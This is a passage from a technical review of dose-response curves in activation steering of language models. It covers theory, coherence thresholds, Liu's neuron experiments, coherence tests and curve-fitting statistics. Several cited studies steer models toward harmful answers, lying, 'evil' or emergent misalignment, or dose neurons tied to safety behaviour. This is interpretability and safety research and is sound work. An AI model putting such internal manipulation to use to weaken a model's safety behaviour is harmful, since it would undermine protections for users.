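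Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that this pattern holds generally in their model: as α increases, every token's probability rises and then falls, except that tokens with the highest M always rise and those with the lowest always fall. Tokens outside the target concept peak before tokens inside it, so there may be a range of doses at which words for the concept dominate but no single word does.

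They also proved that the total probability of the target concept always rises with the dose, as it does in the bottom row of the table. They write the rise as a tanh function, which is the S-shaped curve above rescaled to run from −1 to 1. This is a weaker result than it looks, because any changing probability can be written this way if the dose axis can be stretched freely, and their formula contains such a stretch. In the table, the log-odds of a joyful word rise by 1.4 between doses 0 and 1 and by 1.8 between doses 3 and 4, so they don't follow quite a straight line. Beyond the tanh form, the proof shows that the log-odds of the target concept never fall and that their slope can't exceed the gap between the highest and lowest M. Pinto points out that the stretch depends on the context and that the theorem covers one context at a time, so it can't be used to predict how a curve will shift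 between two settings.

Concepts whose tokens have neither the highest nor the lowest M lose all their probability at very large doses of either sign. The paper's prose describes them as returning to their unsteered probability, but its formula and proof give zero.

### The cost of a small dose

The same model gives a result about damage. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts text, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that for small doses it increases by approximately

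½ · V · α²

where V is the variance of M under the unsteered probabilities, averaged over contexts. There is no term proportional to α, because a perfectly trained model is already at the lowest possible loss, and the loss curve is flat at its lowest point.

In the four-token example, doubling the dose from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly doubles the gain in joyful words, from 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points, but quadruples the increase in loss, from 0.002 to 0.008. Smaller doses therefore add less loss for each point gained. Pinto reasoned that a sensitivity measure based on the initial slope of a loss like this would be zero for every direction, and so used responses that distinguish a push toward the behaviour from a push away from it.

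Taimeskhanov and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describe it as the first mathematical analysis of steering strength. But Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, had already derived a tanh curve for behaviour and a quadratic one for damage. They scored behaviour as the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one. If steering changes the final activation in a way that separates the two kinds of answer by some margin, the score is at least

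tanh(κα + arctanh(B₀))

where B₀ is the score without steering and κ combines the margin with a constant for the model. For damage, they assumed that steering adds random noise to the logits of the likely answers to unrelated questions. Under that assumption, the probability of a correct answer has an upper limit that falls with the square of a small dose.

Because these are only bounds, the true curves could have other shapes. For example, the unsteered model might answer a question correctly 80% of the time. If the bound's tightness is 0.25 and its curvature is 0.5, which are plausible values in the experiments, the upper limit starts at 94% and falls to 80% only at a dose of about 4.9, ignoring rare tokens. Below that dose, the theorem is compatible with no damage.

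Wolf and colleagues steered two versions of Llama 2 13B on harmful requests and racist statements. Behaviour did follow a tanh-like curve, and accuracy on exam questions fell roughly as a parabola. However, the values of κ that fitted the behaviour were between 0.5 and 3, while direct estimates from the activations were between 0.1 and 0.4. Behaviour can change faster than a lower bound, but because of this gap, the activations alone would have predicted the required dose poorly.

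### What happens at very large doses

In the simplified model, the loss keeps growing with the dose, but in a transformer, normalisation stops this growth. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved this for the standard transformer design, without the assumptions about concepts or perfect training.

Every block reads a normalised vector, so the update it adds to the residual stream is bounded in size, however large the dose. The final activation is the sum of the original activation, the later updates and the added vector αv, and only αv can grow without limit. Suppose the original activation has length 80 and the later updates together never exceed length 200. If αv has length 8,000, the other terms can turn the final activation away from v by only about 2 degrees. After the final normalisation, almost nothing but the direction v remains, and the final matrix converts it into nearly the same next-token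 probabilities for every prompt. A large negative dose has the same effect with −v.

The log-odds therefore can't rise in a straight line forever, and the plateau need not be 100%. If v on its own gives a 70% chance of a joyful next word, the curve must end at 70%, even if it was higher along the way. The proof requires a non-zero vector at every token position and doesn't give the dose needed to approach the limit.

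In *Belief Dynamics*, Bigelow and colleagues found that at large coefficients, outside their main range, the probability of an in-character answer went back to 50%, even after many examples. Independence from the prompt would also explain this result. In each of their persona sets, "yes" was the in-character answer to half the questions and "no" to the other half, so a model whose choice no longer depended on the question would score exactly 50% on average, however strongly it leaned toward one answer. They did not test this explanation. They suggest that the concept may be linear only in part of activation space.

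Output can become incoherent well before this limit, at a dose that depends on the layer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that coherence collapsed at a late layer where the same coefficients applied about 2.5 times as much force as they had two layers earlier.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on eleven language models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen3 with 8 billion. The others included Llama 2, Mistral, and versions of GPT-2 and Gemma 3. They steered toward twelve concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics.

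The predictions about loss held up best. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy rose on both sides of dose zero in every model and levelled off at large doses. Most of the plotted tokens rose in probability and then fell, while a few kept rising. The plots include only the eight most probable tokens at a coefficient of 200, which favours tokens that are probable at high doses, so they don't show how common each pattern is across the vocabulary. Many of the tokens fitted the concept, such as "laughter" for joy and "murderous" for evil. The theory predicted that the tokens with the highest M would take over, but they generally didn't, except when the last layer was steered, where a transformer most resembles the simplified model.

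The S-shaped curve for whole concepts was less reliable. The researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every dose and asked another model, Gemma 3 12B, whether the concept was present. They describe the prediction as "more often true than false". Curves were less clean for lying than for joy, more erratic when the researchers steered early layers, and less consistent in Llama 2. Sometimes a punctuation mark became the most probable token and the output degenerated.

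The judge caused at least one departure from the S-shape. Steering Gemma 3 1B toward evil made the measured presence of the concept rise, dip and rise again. The early rise came from the judge wrongly counting words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter prompt with examples removed most of it. Because that prompt was written after the odd curve appeared, the corrected result supports the S-shape less strongly than a clean curve on the first attempt would have.

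The original judge also had instructions to accept any word linked to the concept, even if the sentence made no sense. A high plateau on these curves can therefore include many nonsensical sentences about joy, so it is weak evidence of whether the steered model is still usable.

### Separating preference from utility

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, tried to measure the behaviour and the damage separately. For each prompt they took two fixed answers, one that expresses the target concept and one that expresses its opposite, with probabilities P₊ and P₋. They defined

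preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋))

Preference compares the two answers with each other, while utility compares their combined probability with that of everything else the model might write. Suppose steering changes P₊ from 30% to 40% and P₋ from 60% to 5%. The target answer gains only 10 percentage points, but preference rises from −0.7 to 2.1. Utility falls from 2.2 to −0.2 because the model now puts more than half its probability on other outputs. Counting only target answers would make the direction look weak, even though it strongly changed the balance between the two answers and did a lot of damage.

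The separation depends on the assumption that preference and utility are independent, so that each answer's probability is the product of the two. The utility measure is also narrow. If steering made the model write a different but equally good restaurant review, measured utility would fall just as it would if the review were gibberish.

Xu and colleagues applied the measures to Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, using steering vectors and two kinds of trained weight change, each multiplied by an adjustable factor. Preference generally rose linearly at small doses, followed a curve at intermediate ones and then flattened. Utility was highest near dose zero, fell as the dose grew in either direction and eventually stabilised.

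They attribute the loss of utility to activations leaving the region that ordinary inputs occupy. Their model includes a validity factor D(α), which is close to 1 inside that region and shrinks outside it. Preference is (aα + c)·D(α) + b, so the straight-line rise competes with falling validity. Utility has no straight-line term and depends on the dose only through D. For D they chose a convenient formula:

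D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−q)

Here α₀ is the dose at which validity is highest, L sets how far the dose can move from it before validity drops, and q sets how fast validity then declines. Positive and negative doses have separate values of all three.

The formula can produce quite different curves depending on q. With a = 1, α₀ = 0, L = 25 and q = 0.5, the term aα·D(α) is 1.0 at dose 1, 3.5 at dose 5 and 4.9 at dose 20, where it is levelling off. With q = 1, the values are 1.0, 2.5 and 1.2, so preference rises and then falls. With q below 0.5, it would keep rising. Counting both signs, the preference curve has nine adjustable numbers, so a close fit is only modest evidence for the explanation behind it.

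The curves fit closely, with R² (the share of variation that a curve accounts for) above 0.95 in most cases. Xu and colleagues then used the curves fitted to their training examples to predict responses on new examples. For preference, 9 of the 42 curves had a negative R², meaning they did worse than predicting the average. Most of the failures involved trained weight changes on a benchmark with only eight test examples per concept. Only 1 of the 18 curves for steering vectors failed this way, though average R² fell to between 0.53 and 0.88, depending on the model and method. Refitting the curves to the new examples usually restored a close match, so the general shape carries over to new prompts better than the fitted parameters do.

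In some cases a small dose slightly improved utility. A real model can predict a particular set of answers imperfectly, which leaves room for a small dose to help. Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily harms overall performance, but their proof assumes a model that already predicts its data perfectly.

The claim about abnormal activations remains an assumption. Xu and colleagues obtained D from the same curves it is supposed to explain, and they didn't measure how far the steered activations were from ordinary ones. The simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues has no region of normal activations, but its loss still rises because steering moves probability away from the right words. When validity peaks at dose zero, D also falls with the square of the dose at small doses, so telling the two explanations apart there would require measuring the activations directly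 rather than relying on the shape of the damage.

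## The range of doses in which output stays coherent

An intervention has a usable range if the target behaviour changes at a lower dose than the one that breaks the output. The range runs from the smallest dose that produces a stated change in the behaviour, such as a switch on half of the test prompts, to the largest dose at which the output still passes a stated test of coherence. If the output breaks before the behaviour changes, no dose can produce the change and keep the output coherent.

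### A neuron that turns addition into multiplication

Liu found a neuron in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B that can make the model multiply when the prompt asks it to add. The dose is a multiple of the vector that the neuron normally adds to the residual stream, and only negative multiples cause the switch. At a suitable dose, the model continues "3+4=" with "3×4=12". Liu counted a success only when the answer matched the product exactly, so nobody had to judge whether the text was coherent.

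Liu states doses as the cosine between the steered activation and that vector, which the rotation formula converts to a relative dose. The model adds until the cosine reaches 0.3 to 0.4, then switches to multiplying. Its output starts to fail at about 0.75 and collapses near 0.84, and at 0.90 it doesn't give the product for any prompt. In relative doses, the switch comes at 0.31 to 0.44 and the collapse at about 1.5, so the highest usable dose is between 3.5 and 5 times the lowest. A sweep through relative doses of 0.2, 2 and 20 would miss the effect, because 0.2 is below the switch and the other two are above the collapse.

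The lower threshold also depends on how much text the experimenter reads. No prompt switched within the first six generated tokens at any of 13 doses. In the middle of the range, the switch appeared by the eighth token, and larger doses didn't make it appear earlier. An experimenter who looked only at next-token probabilities would have concluded that the neuron has no effect on addition.

None of ten random neurons from the same layer caused the switch at comparable doses, and the model generally kept adding correctly. Because only ten were tested, the 95% confidence interval for the share of neurons that would cause it extends up to 28%. The chosen neuron caused the switch even when the prompt contained worked examples of addition.

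### The dose at which output collapses

To see where collapse usually happens, Liu dosed 24 random neurons in each of six models and later added two more models. Liu counted output as collapsed when its distinct-bigram ratio fell below 0.30. This ratio is the number of different two-word sequences in a text divided by the total number of two-word sequences.

| Model | Participation ratio | Average relative dose at collapse |
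|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 184 | 1.79 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 18.7 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.7 | 1.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.3 | 1.46 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 27.5 | 1.43 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 5.4 | 1.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.1 | 1.37 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.1 | 0.31 |

In seven models, the output collapsed when the added vector was about 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as the activation. Individual neurons vary a good deal around these averages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation was 29% of the mean, so collapse at any ratio from 1.0 to 1.9 would be ordinary.

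Gemma-3-4B's output collapsed at about a fifth of the usual dose. Liu explains this with the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions account for an activation's length. The ratio would be 10 if the length were split equally among ten dimensions. Gemma's ratio of 1.1 means that nearly all of the length lies in one dimension, so a vector that is short compared with the whole activation can still swamp everything outside that dimension.

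A rough calculation supports this. On the standard definition, a ratio of 1.1 means that one dimension holds about 95% of the squared length, which leaves the other dimensions with about 22% of the activation's length. A relative dose of 0.31 is 1.4 times that remainder, and 1.4 is also the relative dose at which the other models collapse. Because the ratio is rounded, the multiple could be anywhere from 1.2 (for a ratio of 1.15) to 2.0 (for a ratio of 1.05). The concentration of length in one dimension may also explain why Lim and colleagues needed about a tenth of the usual relative dose for Gemma 3.

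Outside this extreme case, the participation ratio predicts the collapse dose poorly. The rank correlation between the two is 0.67 across the eight models, which is not statistically significant, and it drops to 0.5 without Gemma. Phi-3.5-mini has the second most concentrated activations but tolerates about as large a dose as Qwen3-4B.

### Predicting the range in advance

Liu concedes that the rule "control is possible when the lower threshold is below the upper one" is close to a definition. The real test is whether anyone can predict the thresholds. Liu recorded predictions for 15 neurons linked to safety behaviour in five models before dosing them. Liu predicted the upper thresholds from the model's weights, the lengths of its activations on generic text and a constant for the model family.

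The mean error was 0.14 on the cosine scale, or about 0.07 for neurons in the first four-fifths of the layers. Because the cosine changes slowly at high doses, an error of 0.14 can correspond to a large error in dose. A predicted cosine of 0.82 corresponds to a relative dose of 1.4, but an error of 0.14 in either direction would put the dose at 0.9 or 3.4.

Fourteen of the neurons had a numerical prediction for the upper threshold. Guessing a relative dose of 1.5 for every Qwen and Llama neuron and 0.31 for the two Gemma neurons is just as accurate, with a mean error of 0.14 on Liu's published values. Knowing that Gemma is fragile clearly helped, but on this small set the calculations for individual neurons added no accuracy.

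Liu also predicted whether each of the 15 neurons would have a usable range, and was right for 11. Ten neurons had one, so always guessing "yes" would have been right for 10. The lower threshold was harder to predict than the upper one. Based on the type of behaviour, Liu estimated a cosine of 0.45 for nearly every neuron, but the measured values ran from 0.22 to 0.70, a fourfold range in relative dose. Liu tried and failed to derive the lower threshold from the model's response to small doses, and treats it as something to measure.

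Two of the four wrong verdicts were for neurons near the end of the network. Their output became incoherent before the behaviour changed, probably because too few layers remained to act on the added vector. Liu had expected a third neuron to fail because clamping it at a large fixed value had produced broken text, but a finer sweep found a usable range of negative values. The fourth neuron had a weak effect, just short of the cut-off.

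### A narrower range for the Eiffel Tower

In 2024 Anthropic briefly let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model steered to keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. A later experiment tried to recreate it with an open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a sparse autoencoder feature for the Eiffel Tower. The experimenter added the feature's direction at layer 15 with a range of coefficients. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it mentioned the tower, followed the instruction and read fluently.

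The best dose was about half the typical activation length, and the usable range around it was narrow. At lower doses the answers rarely mentioned the tower, and at higher doses they degenerated into strings such as "E E E E E". Even the best dose was a poor compromise, with average ratings of about 0.75 for mentioning the tower, 1.5 for following instructions and 1.0 for fluency.

Those averages make the result look better than it was. The experimenter also took the harmonic mean of each answer's three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. An answer whose ratings matched the three averages would have a harmonic mean of 1.0, but the average harmonic mean was about 0.45. Many answers must have received a zero on at least one rating, for instance by being fluent without mentioning the tower.

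The usable range also differed between prompts. With a coefficient of 8, the model said it was a large metal structure when asked "Who are you?", but its answer to a request for business ideas showed no obvious effect. With a coefficient of 11, the business answer mentioned the tower, but the answer to "Who are you?" was gibberish. Neither coefficient worked for both prompts. A range measured on a whole test set can therefore be narrower than the range for any single prompt in it.

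Sampling at a lower temperature, which favours probable tokens, and penalising repeated tokens made the steered answers more fluent without reducing mentions of the tower. Neither setting changes the added vector, so the highest dose at which output stays coherent depends on how tokens are sampled as well as on the activations.

*Same recipe, different curves*, a small experiment on making text more formal, found even lower usable doses. In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect peaked at a relative dose of 0.04 to 0.055, then reversed as the text degenerated. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect kept growing up to 0.197, the highest dose at which the text stayed coherent. This limit differed widely across three experiments on versions of the same Llama model.

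| What the experimenter added | Relative dose | Meaning of that dose |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors of random neurons (Liu) | 1.46 | Average point of collapse into repetition |
| Eiffel Tower feature | About 0.5 | Best compromise, with fluency already reduced |
| Formality direction (*Same recipe, different curves*) | 0.197 | Last dose to pass tests of repetition and perplexity |

Differences between the directions probably explain part of the gap. A random neuron's vector may do little until it overwhelms the activation, whereas a direction chosen for its effect on text changes the output sooner. But Liu's arithmetic neuron has a strong effect, and output still stayed coherent at a dose of about 1.5, so the directions can't explain the whole gap. The tests of coherence also differed, and a ratio below 0.30 marks a late stage of breakdown.

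### How the test of coherence moves the upper threshold

Experimenters need a test of coherence because broken text can score high on the target behaviour. In *Same recipe, different curves*, the largest apparent gain in formality came from repetitive nonsense. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) steered a model to write calmer or stormier prose for an art installation. They added a coherence rating because their measure of storminess could have given degenerate passages the highest scores.

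Counting repetition is the test that takes the least computation, but its result depends on the length of the text. "The sea the sea the sea" contains five two-word sequences, two of them distinct, so the ratio of distinct sequences to total sequences is 0.4, which passes Liu's cut-off of 0.30. Repeated until it is 20 words long, the same phrase scores 0.11 and fails. Liu also found that the ratio wrongly indicates collapse in fluent text longer than about 128 tokens, because ordinary phrases recur. In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, the word-based ratio is always 1, so Liu counted distinct characters instead. The test also fails to detect text that is fluent but off topic.

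Perplexity under the unmodified model measures how poorly that model predicts the steered text. It is high for scrambled words, but also for a sudden reference to the Eiffel Tower in business advice, so the test can penalise an intervention for succeeding. It can also miss repetition, because a phrase that has already appeared ten times is easy to predict. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) reduced the first problem by changing the prompt used for scoring. They steered models toward honesty or compassion against a system prompt with instructions to do the opposite. They scored each answer by how well the unsteered model predicted it when prompted to be honest or compassionate.

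A judge model can detect failures that word counts miss, but the experimenter must still choose a cut-off. Herbster and colleagues kept doses that preserved at least 90% of the unsteered model's coherence rating. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, accepted any answer rated at least 50 out of 100. If the unsteered model averages 95, the first rule requires an average of at least 85.5, while the second accepts individual answers rated as low as 50. The same responses can therefore give quite different upper thresholds under the two rules.

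The strictest test is whether the model can still do other tasks. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models on seven behaviours in both directions, which gave 56 cases. For each case, Raj looked for the most effective dose that kept the loss of accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks within a limit. There was a usable dose in 24 cases when the limit was 1 percentage point, in 55 when it was 3 points, and in all 56 when it was 5 points.

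Some of those 32 failures may be due to statistical uncertainty. Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit, and each benchmark had about 1,500 questions. A dose that changed 6% of the answers, half for better and half for worse, would fail the 1-point limit even though accuracy had not fallen. On new questions, only 9 of the 24 doses chosen under the 1-point limit kept both their effect and the required accuracy, compared with 40 of 55 under the 3-point limit.

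Doses that passed these benchmarks could still make output worse on other tasks. At the doses chosen under the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by about 10 points on average, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. In open-ended writing, some steered replies from Llama 3.1 had not ended after 4,096 tokens, a failure that multiple-choice questions can't reveal.

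The upper threshold can also fall as a conversation goes on. Herbster and colleagues chose doses using single replies, then tested them in conversations of five or ten turns. Adding the same vector at every token made the model repeat itself within and across turns. Methods that corrected only the tokens on the wrong side of a boundary caused much less repetition.

Long outputs can break down without any intervention, so they must be compared with outputs at dose zero. Wei and colleagues let a model write endlessly from its own earlier text. A judge rated 65% of passages as degenerate when a fixed set of steering strengths followed the planned storm, and 50% without steering. Attributing all of the breakdown to the dose would have greatly overstated its effect.

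### Does discarding incoherent outputs bias the curve?

Excluding incoherent replies can make a dose-response curve appear to turn down, because the prompts that remain at a high dose may differ from those that drop out. Suppose intervening on a direction produces a behaviour in 50 of 100 replies at a moderate dose, and all 100 are coherent. At a higher dose, 40 of the 50 affected prompts produce gibberish. The other 10 still show the behaviour, and so do 10 of the previously unaffected prompts. The rate among coherent replies falls from 50% to 33% (20 of 60), even though no coherent reply has reverted to the old behaviour.

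The bias can also go the other way. If 40 of the resistant prompts had collapsed instead, the rate among the remaining 60 would have risen to at least 83%, even though the direction was no more effective.

Nadaf ran into the first problem when steering Qwen2.5-14B toward broadly harmful answers. One dose past the usable range, the rate of harmful answers among coherent ones fell because so few coherent answers were left, which could be mistaken for recovery. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) instead divided the number of answers that were both coherent and harmful by the total number of prompts. This keeps the denominator fixed, but the score still falls when the output breaks down, as it did at their higher doses. A falling score can therefore mean either weaker steering or more gibberish, and readers need the share of coherent answers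 to know which.

Another approach is to compare only prompts that gave a usable answer under both conditions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) did this for fine-tuned models and found a correlation of 1.00 between the corrected and original results across 752 comparisons. That is reassuring for fine-tuning, but the same approach may discard far more answers at doses near the upper threshold. Raj removed a prompt's results at all three doses (negative, zero and positive) whenever one reply failed to end. This affected only 12 of 288 sets, so it can't have changed the overall averages much, but all 12 came from Llama 3.1.

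Matching prompts makes the comparison fair but doesn't show what the discarded prompts would have done. When many are discarded, an experimenter can still calculate upper and lower limits on the rate of the behaviour. In the invented example, 20 of 100 prompts gave coherent replies with the behaviour and 40 gave gibberish. If those 40 had stayed coherent, the rate could have been anywhere from 20% to 60%. That range includes the original 50%, so the experimenter can't tell whether the direction's effect on behaviour weakened at the higher dose.

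## Fitting response curves and comparing models and settings

To compare two models, or one model in two settings, an experimenter has to reduce thousands of outputs to a few numbers. That means choosing a measure of the response, running a set of doses, fitting a curve and summarising it. A poor choice at any of these steps can create a spurious difference or hide a real one.

### Choosing a readout

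The shape of a response curve depends on the readout, which is the number used to record the response to one prompt. For example, if the log-odds of "yes" are d − 3 at dose d, the logit difference rises linearly, the probability of "yes" follows an S-shaped curve, and the most probable answer flips at dose 3.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, used the logit difference because it is likely to respond more linearly than a probability. Their questions had two options, A and B, whose tokens consistently had the two highest logits. The logit difference is less reliable at high doses because it ignores every other token, so a model that is about to write gibberish can still have a higher logit for A than for B.

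Binary labels, such as "refused" or "complied", suit free text, but they discard information about how close each prompt was to switching labels, so they need more prompts. A plain rate can also mix a change in the model's general inclination to act with a change in its judgement about when to act. If steering makes a model act more often on every question, the rate rises even though its judgement hasn't improved. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses binary answers about whether a model should act to calculate two measures from signal detection theory. The criterion measures the general inclination to act, and d′ measures how well the model tells cases that call for action from those that don't.

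A judge model can give a finer score. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, had GPT-4.1 rate how strongly each answer showed a trait, from 0 to 100. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, and discarded an answer if the judge put less than 25% of its probability on numbers. A rise from 40 to 50 on such a scale need not mean the same increase in the trait as a rise from 80 to 90, so the midpoint of the curve depends partly on how the judge uses the scale.

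Estimates of potency also depend on when the response is measured. Harris and colleagues treated a breast cancer cell line with two drugs that took about 48 hours to reach their full effect. The standard count of living cells at a fixed time gave midpoint doses less than a fifth of those based on growth rates, which made the drugs look far more potent than they were. The same problem arises with steered text. For example, the effect of Liu's arithmetic neuron appeared only after the first six tokens.

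### Placing the doses

The accuracy of a fitted midpoint depends on the doses around it. *Decoding cell signaling via optimal transport and information theory* describes a poor estimate in a 2026 study of cells exposed to 13 doses of TNF, a protein that triggers inflammation. Most of the response curves were clearly S-shaped, but after four hours the curve for cells without the gene A20 was not, and its fitted midpoint was falsely small. There were enough doses, but they didn't cover the part of the curve that determines the midpoint.

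The best doses to test depend on what the experimenter wants to estimate. Psychologists face the same choice when they measure how people respond to stimuli of different strengths. Their curves have four parameters: a threshold, a slope, a rate of lucky guesses and a rate of lapses. *ALINE* (2025) describes a system that learns which stimulus to test next. When set to estimate the threshold and slope, it concentrated its tests near the threshold. QUEST+, an existing adaptive method, was worse at estimating the guess and lapse rates because its choice of tests depended mostly on the threshold and slope.

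For steering, this suggests a quick first sweep to find where the response changes, followed by several doses close to the midpoint and a few far from it to estimate the plateaus. Pinto located the change with a small trial in chat before running the full set of doses. His minimum of five doses spanning a factor of four leaves little margin. On a Hill curve with steepness 2, doses from half the midpoint to twice the midpoint cover only 20% to 80% of the rise. At steepness 1 they cover 33% to 67%, so both plateaus would have to be guessed.

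Adding doses doesn't help locate the midpoint if they fall outside the range where the response changes. In one data set from an earlier study that Pinto examined, all of the change occurred between two neighbouring doses, so any number of extra doses outside that gap would have left the midpoint just as uncertain.

### Fitting the curve

The Hill and logistic curves are both S-shaped, and an experimenter can make them match at the midpoint. *Exploring Logistic Functions as Robust Alternatives to Hill Functions* (2025) derives the condition. For curves that run from 0 to 1, the slope at the midpoint is n/(4θ) for a Hill curve with steepness n and midpoint θ, and λ/4 for a logistic curve with rate λ. The slopes are equal when λ = n/θ.

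A Hill curve with midpoint 4 and steepness 2 matches a logistic curve with a rate of 0.5 only near the midpoint. At dose 8, the Hill curve is at 80% of its range and the logistic curve is at 88%. At dose 0, they are at 0% and 12%, because the logistic curve approaches its lower plateau only at very negative doses. The logistic form follows from log-odds that rise linearly with dose, and it can fit both positive and negative coefficients. The Hill form starts exactly at the baseline but can fit only one sign.

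If the two forms give different midpoints, the data aren't enough to determine the midpoint. Pinto fitted curves with five formulas to each comparison of chat with an agent. The choice of formula never changed the direction of the midpoint shift, but it changed the size by a factor of up to three. His chosen formula, a four-parameter logistic, was the best by a standard measure of fit in only one of five cases, so the sizes of his shifts are much less certain than their directions.

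Doses with noisier responses should normally count for less in the fit. But if all 200 prompts give the same answer at some dose, as can happen at the extremes, the estimated noise there is zero and that dose would receive infinite weight. The usual remedy is to set a minimum noise level. Software can then mistakenly assign this minimum to a dose whose noise it could not estimate at all.

### Putting an interval around the midpoint

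Suppose an experimenter tests 200 prompts at some dose and the model refuses half of them. The 95% margin of error for the refusal rate is about 7 percentage points. If the rate rises by 25 points per unit of dose there, as it does at the midpoint of the d − 3 curve, a 7-point error in the rate corresponds to an error of about 0.3 units in the dose. On a curve half as steep, the dose error is about 0.6 units. The experimenter therefore needs more prompts to locate the midpoint of a shallower curve equally well.

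Bootstrapping the whole fitting procedure gives an interval for the curve's midpoint. The experimenter draws 200 prompts at random from the original 200, with repeats allowed, and keeps each prompt's replies at every dose. The experimenter then refits the curve to this new set, records its midpoint, and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the recorded midpoints. When comparing two settings that use the same prompts, the experimenter should use the same selection for both in each draw.

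Resampling whole prompts is important because prompts respond so differently that another set of test prompts could give a noticeably different curve. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B. Steering had a positive effect on average, but it had the opposite effect on about a third of prompts. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

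The interval doesn't show whether the curve has the wrong shape. A simple check is to draw a straight line between the two neighbouring measurements on either side of the halfway level, and compare where it crosses that level with the fitted midpoint. If the response is 30% at dose 2 and 60% at dose 4, the line crosses 50% at about dose 3.3. A fitted midpoint of 3 or 3.5 would be reassuring, but a midpoint of 6 would mean that the curve doesn't describe the data. A high correlation between predicted and actual responses, such as Bigelow and colleagues found for their formula, is a weaker check, because the correlation can be high even when the curve's position is slightly wrong.

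### Slope, effect at one dose, or midpoint

Tan and colleagues applied a steering vector with seven multipliers, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the average logit difference. They summarised each curve by the slope of this line, which they called "steerability". *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) ranked behaviours by the same score, and also reported the effect at a multiplier of 1 and the share of prompts on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

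The slope is fitted to every dose, so it is steadier than a single measurement, and it doesn't require doses near collapse. It also works reasonably well in the range for which Tan and colleagues designed it, and the overall trends stayed much the same when they changed the range of multipliers. But any smooth curve looks straight over a narrow enough range, so a good straight-line fit gives no information about the plateau or the dose needed to approach it.

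A line fitted over a wide range of doses can have a slope with the wrong sign. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviours with coefficients from 1 to 20. The trait scores typically rose, peaked at a low or moderate coefficient and then fell, so most personas had a negative slope. To illustrate with invented numbers, a line fitted to scores of 40, 80, 50 and 20 at doses 1, 5, 10 and 15 has a slope of −2.1 points per unit of dose. The slope alone would suggest that this direction suppresses the trait, although the score doubles between doses 1 and 5.

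The effect at one dose is the easiest summary to understand, and it is often the relevant one for someone who will always use that dose, but it is a poor guide to the rest of the curve. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Gemma-3-27B acted more often at the chosen strength, but the criterion shift fitted across the range of strengths was close to zero. The researchers chose that strength using the same benchmark, so it may have looked effective partly by chance.

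The midpoint indicates how much of the intervention is needed, but its value depends on how the experimenter defines halfway. In pharmacology, Harris and colleagues distinguish the EC50, which is the midpoint dose, from the IC50, which is the dose that halves the untreated response, regardless of where the curve levels off. The equivalent choice in steering is between the midpoint and the dose that reaches a fixed level, such as 50% refusals. A curve that levels off at 50% refusals has a midpoint but never quite reaches that fixed level.

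A change in the unit of dose can also look like a change in potency. Bas and Novak found that vectors built from more examples worked best at higher coefficients, and concluded that more data permits stronger steering. They also found that the average difference between positive and negative examples shrank as the number of examples grew. If the vectors became shorter, a higher coefficient may only have restored the original dose. When Tan and colleagues compared vectors from different prompts, they avoided this problem by rescaling all the vectors to the same length.

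### Why a ratio of effects misleads

Researchers often compare settings by dividing the effect in one by the effect in the other. Suppose the log-odds of a behaviour at dose d are d − 3 in setting A and d − 4 in setting B. The curves have the same shape, but B needs one more unit of dose to reach any given level. The effect at dose d is the probability of the behaviour at that dose minus its probability at dose 0.

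| Dose | Probability in A | Probability in B | Effect in A | Effect in B | Effect in B ÷ effect in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2% | | | |
| 1 | 12% | 5% | 7 points | 3 points | 0.41 |
| 3 | 50% | 27% | 45 points | 25 points | 0.55 |
| 5 | 88% | 73% | 83 points | 71 points | 0.86 |
| 7 | 98% | 95% | 93 points | 93 points | 1.00 |
| 8 | 99% | 98% | 95 points | 96 points | 1.02 |

An experimenter who tested only dose 3 would conclude that steering is about half as effective in B. At dose 7 it would seem equally effective in both, and at dose 8 slightly more effective in B. The effect at dose 8 is larger in B because B starts from a lower baseline and so has more room to rise.

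A ratio of 0.55 at dose 3 could also arise if the curve in B had the same midpoint but rose only 55% as far. The ratio would then be 0.55 at every dose. A larger dose would fully compensate for the shift but not for the lower plateau.

Comparing slopes instead of effects has the same problem if the response is a probability. A straight line fitted to doses 0, 1, 2 and 3 is 0.55 times as steep in B as in A, but a line fitted to doses 4, 5, 6 and 7 is 1.83 times as steep in B as in A.

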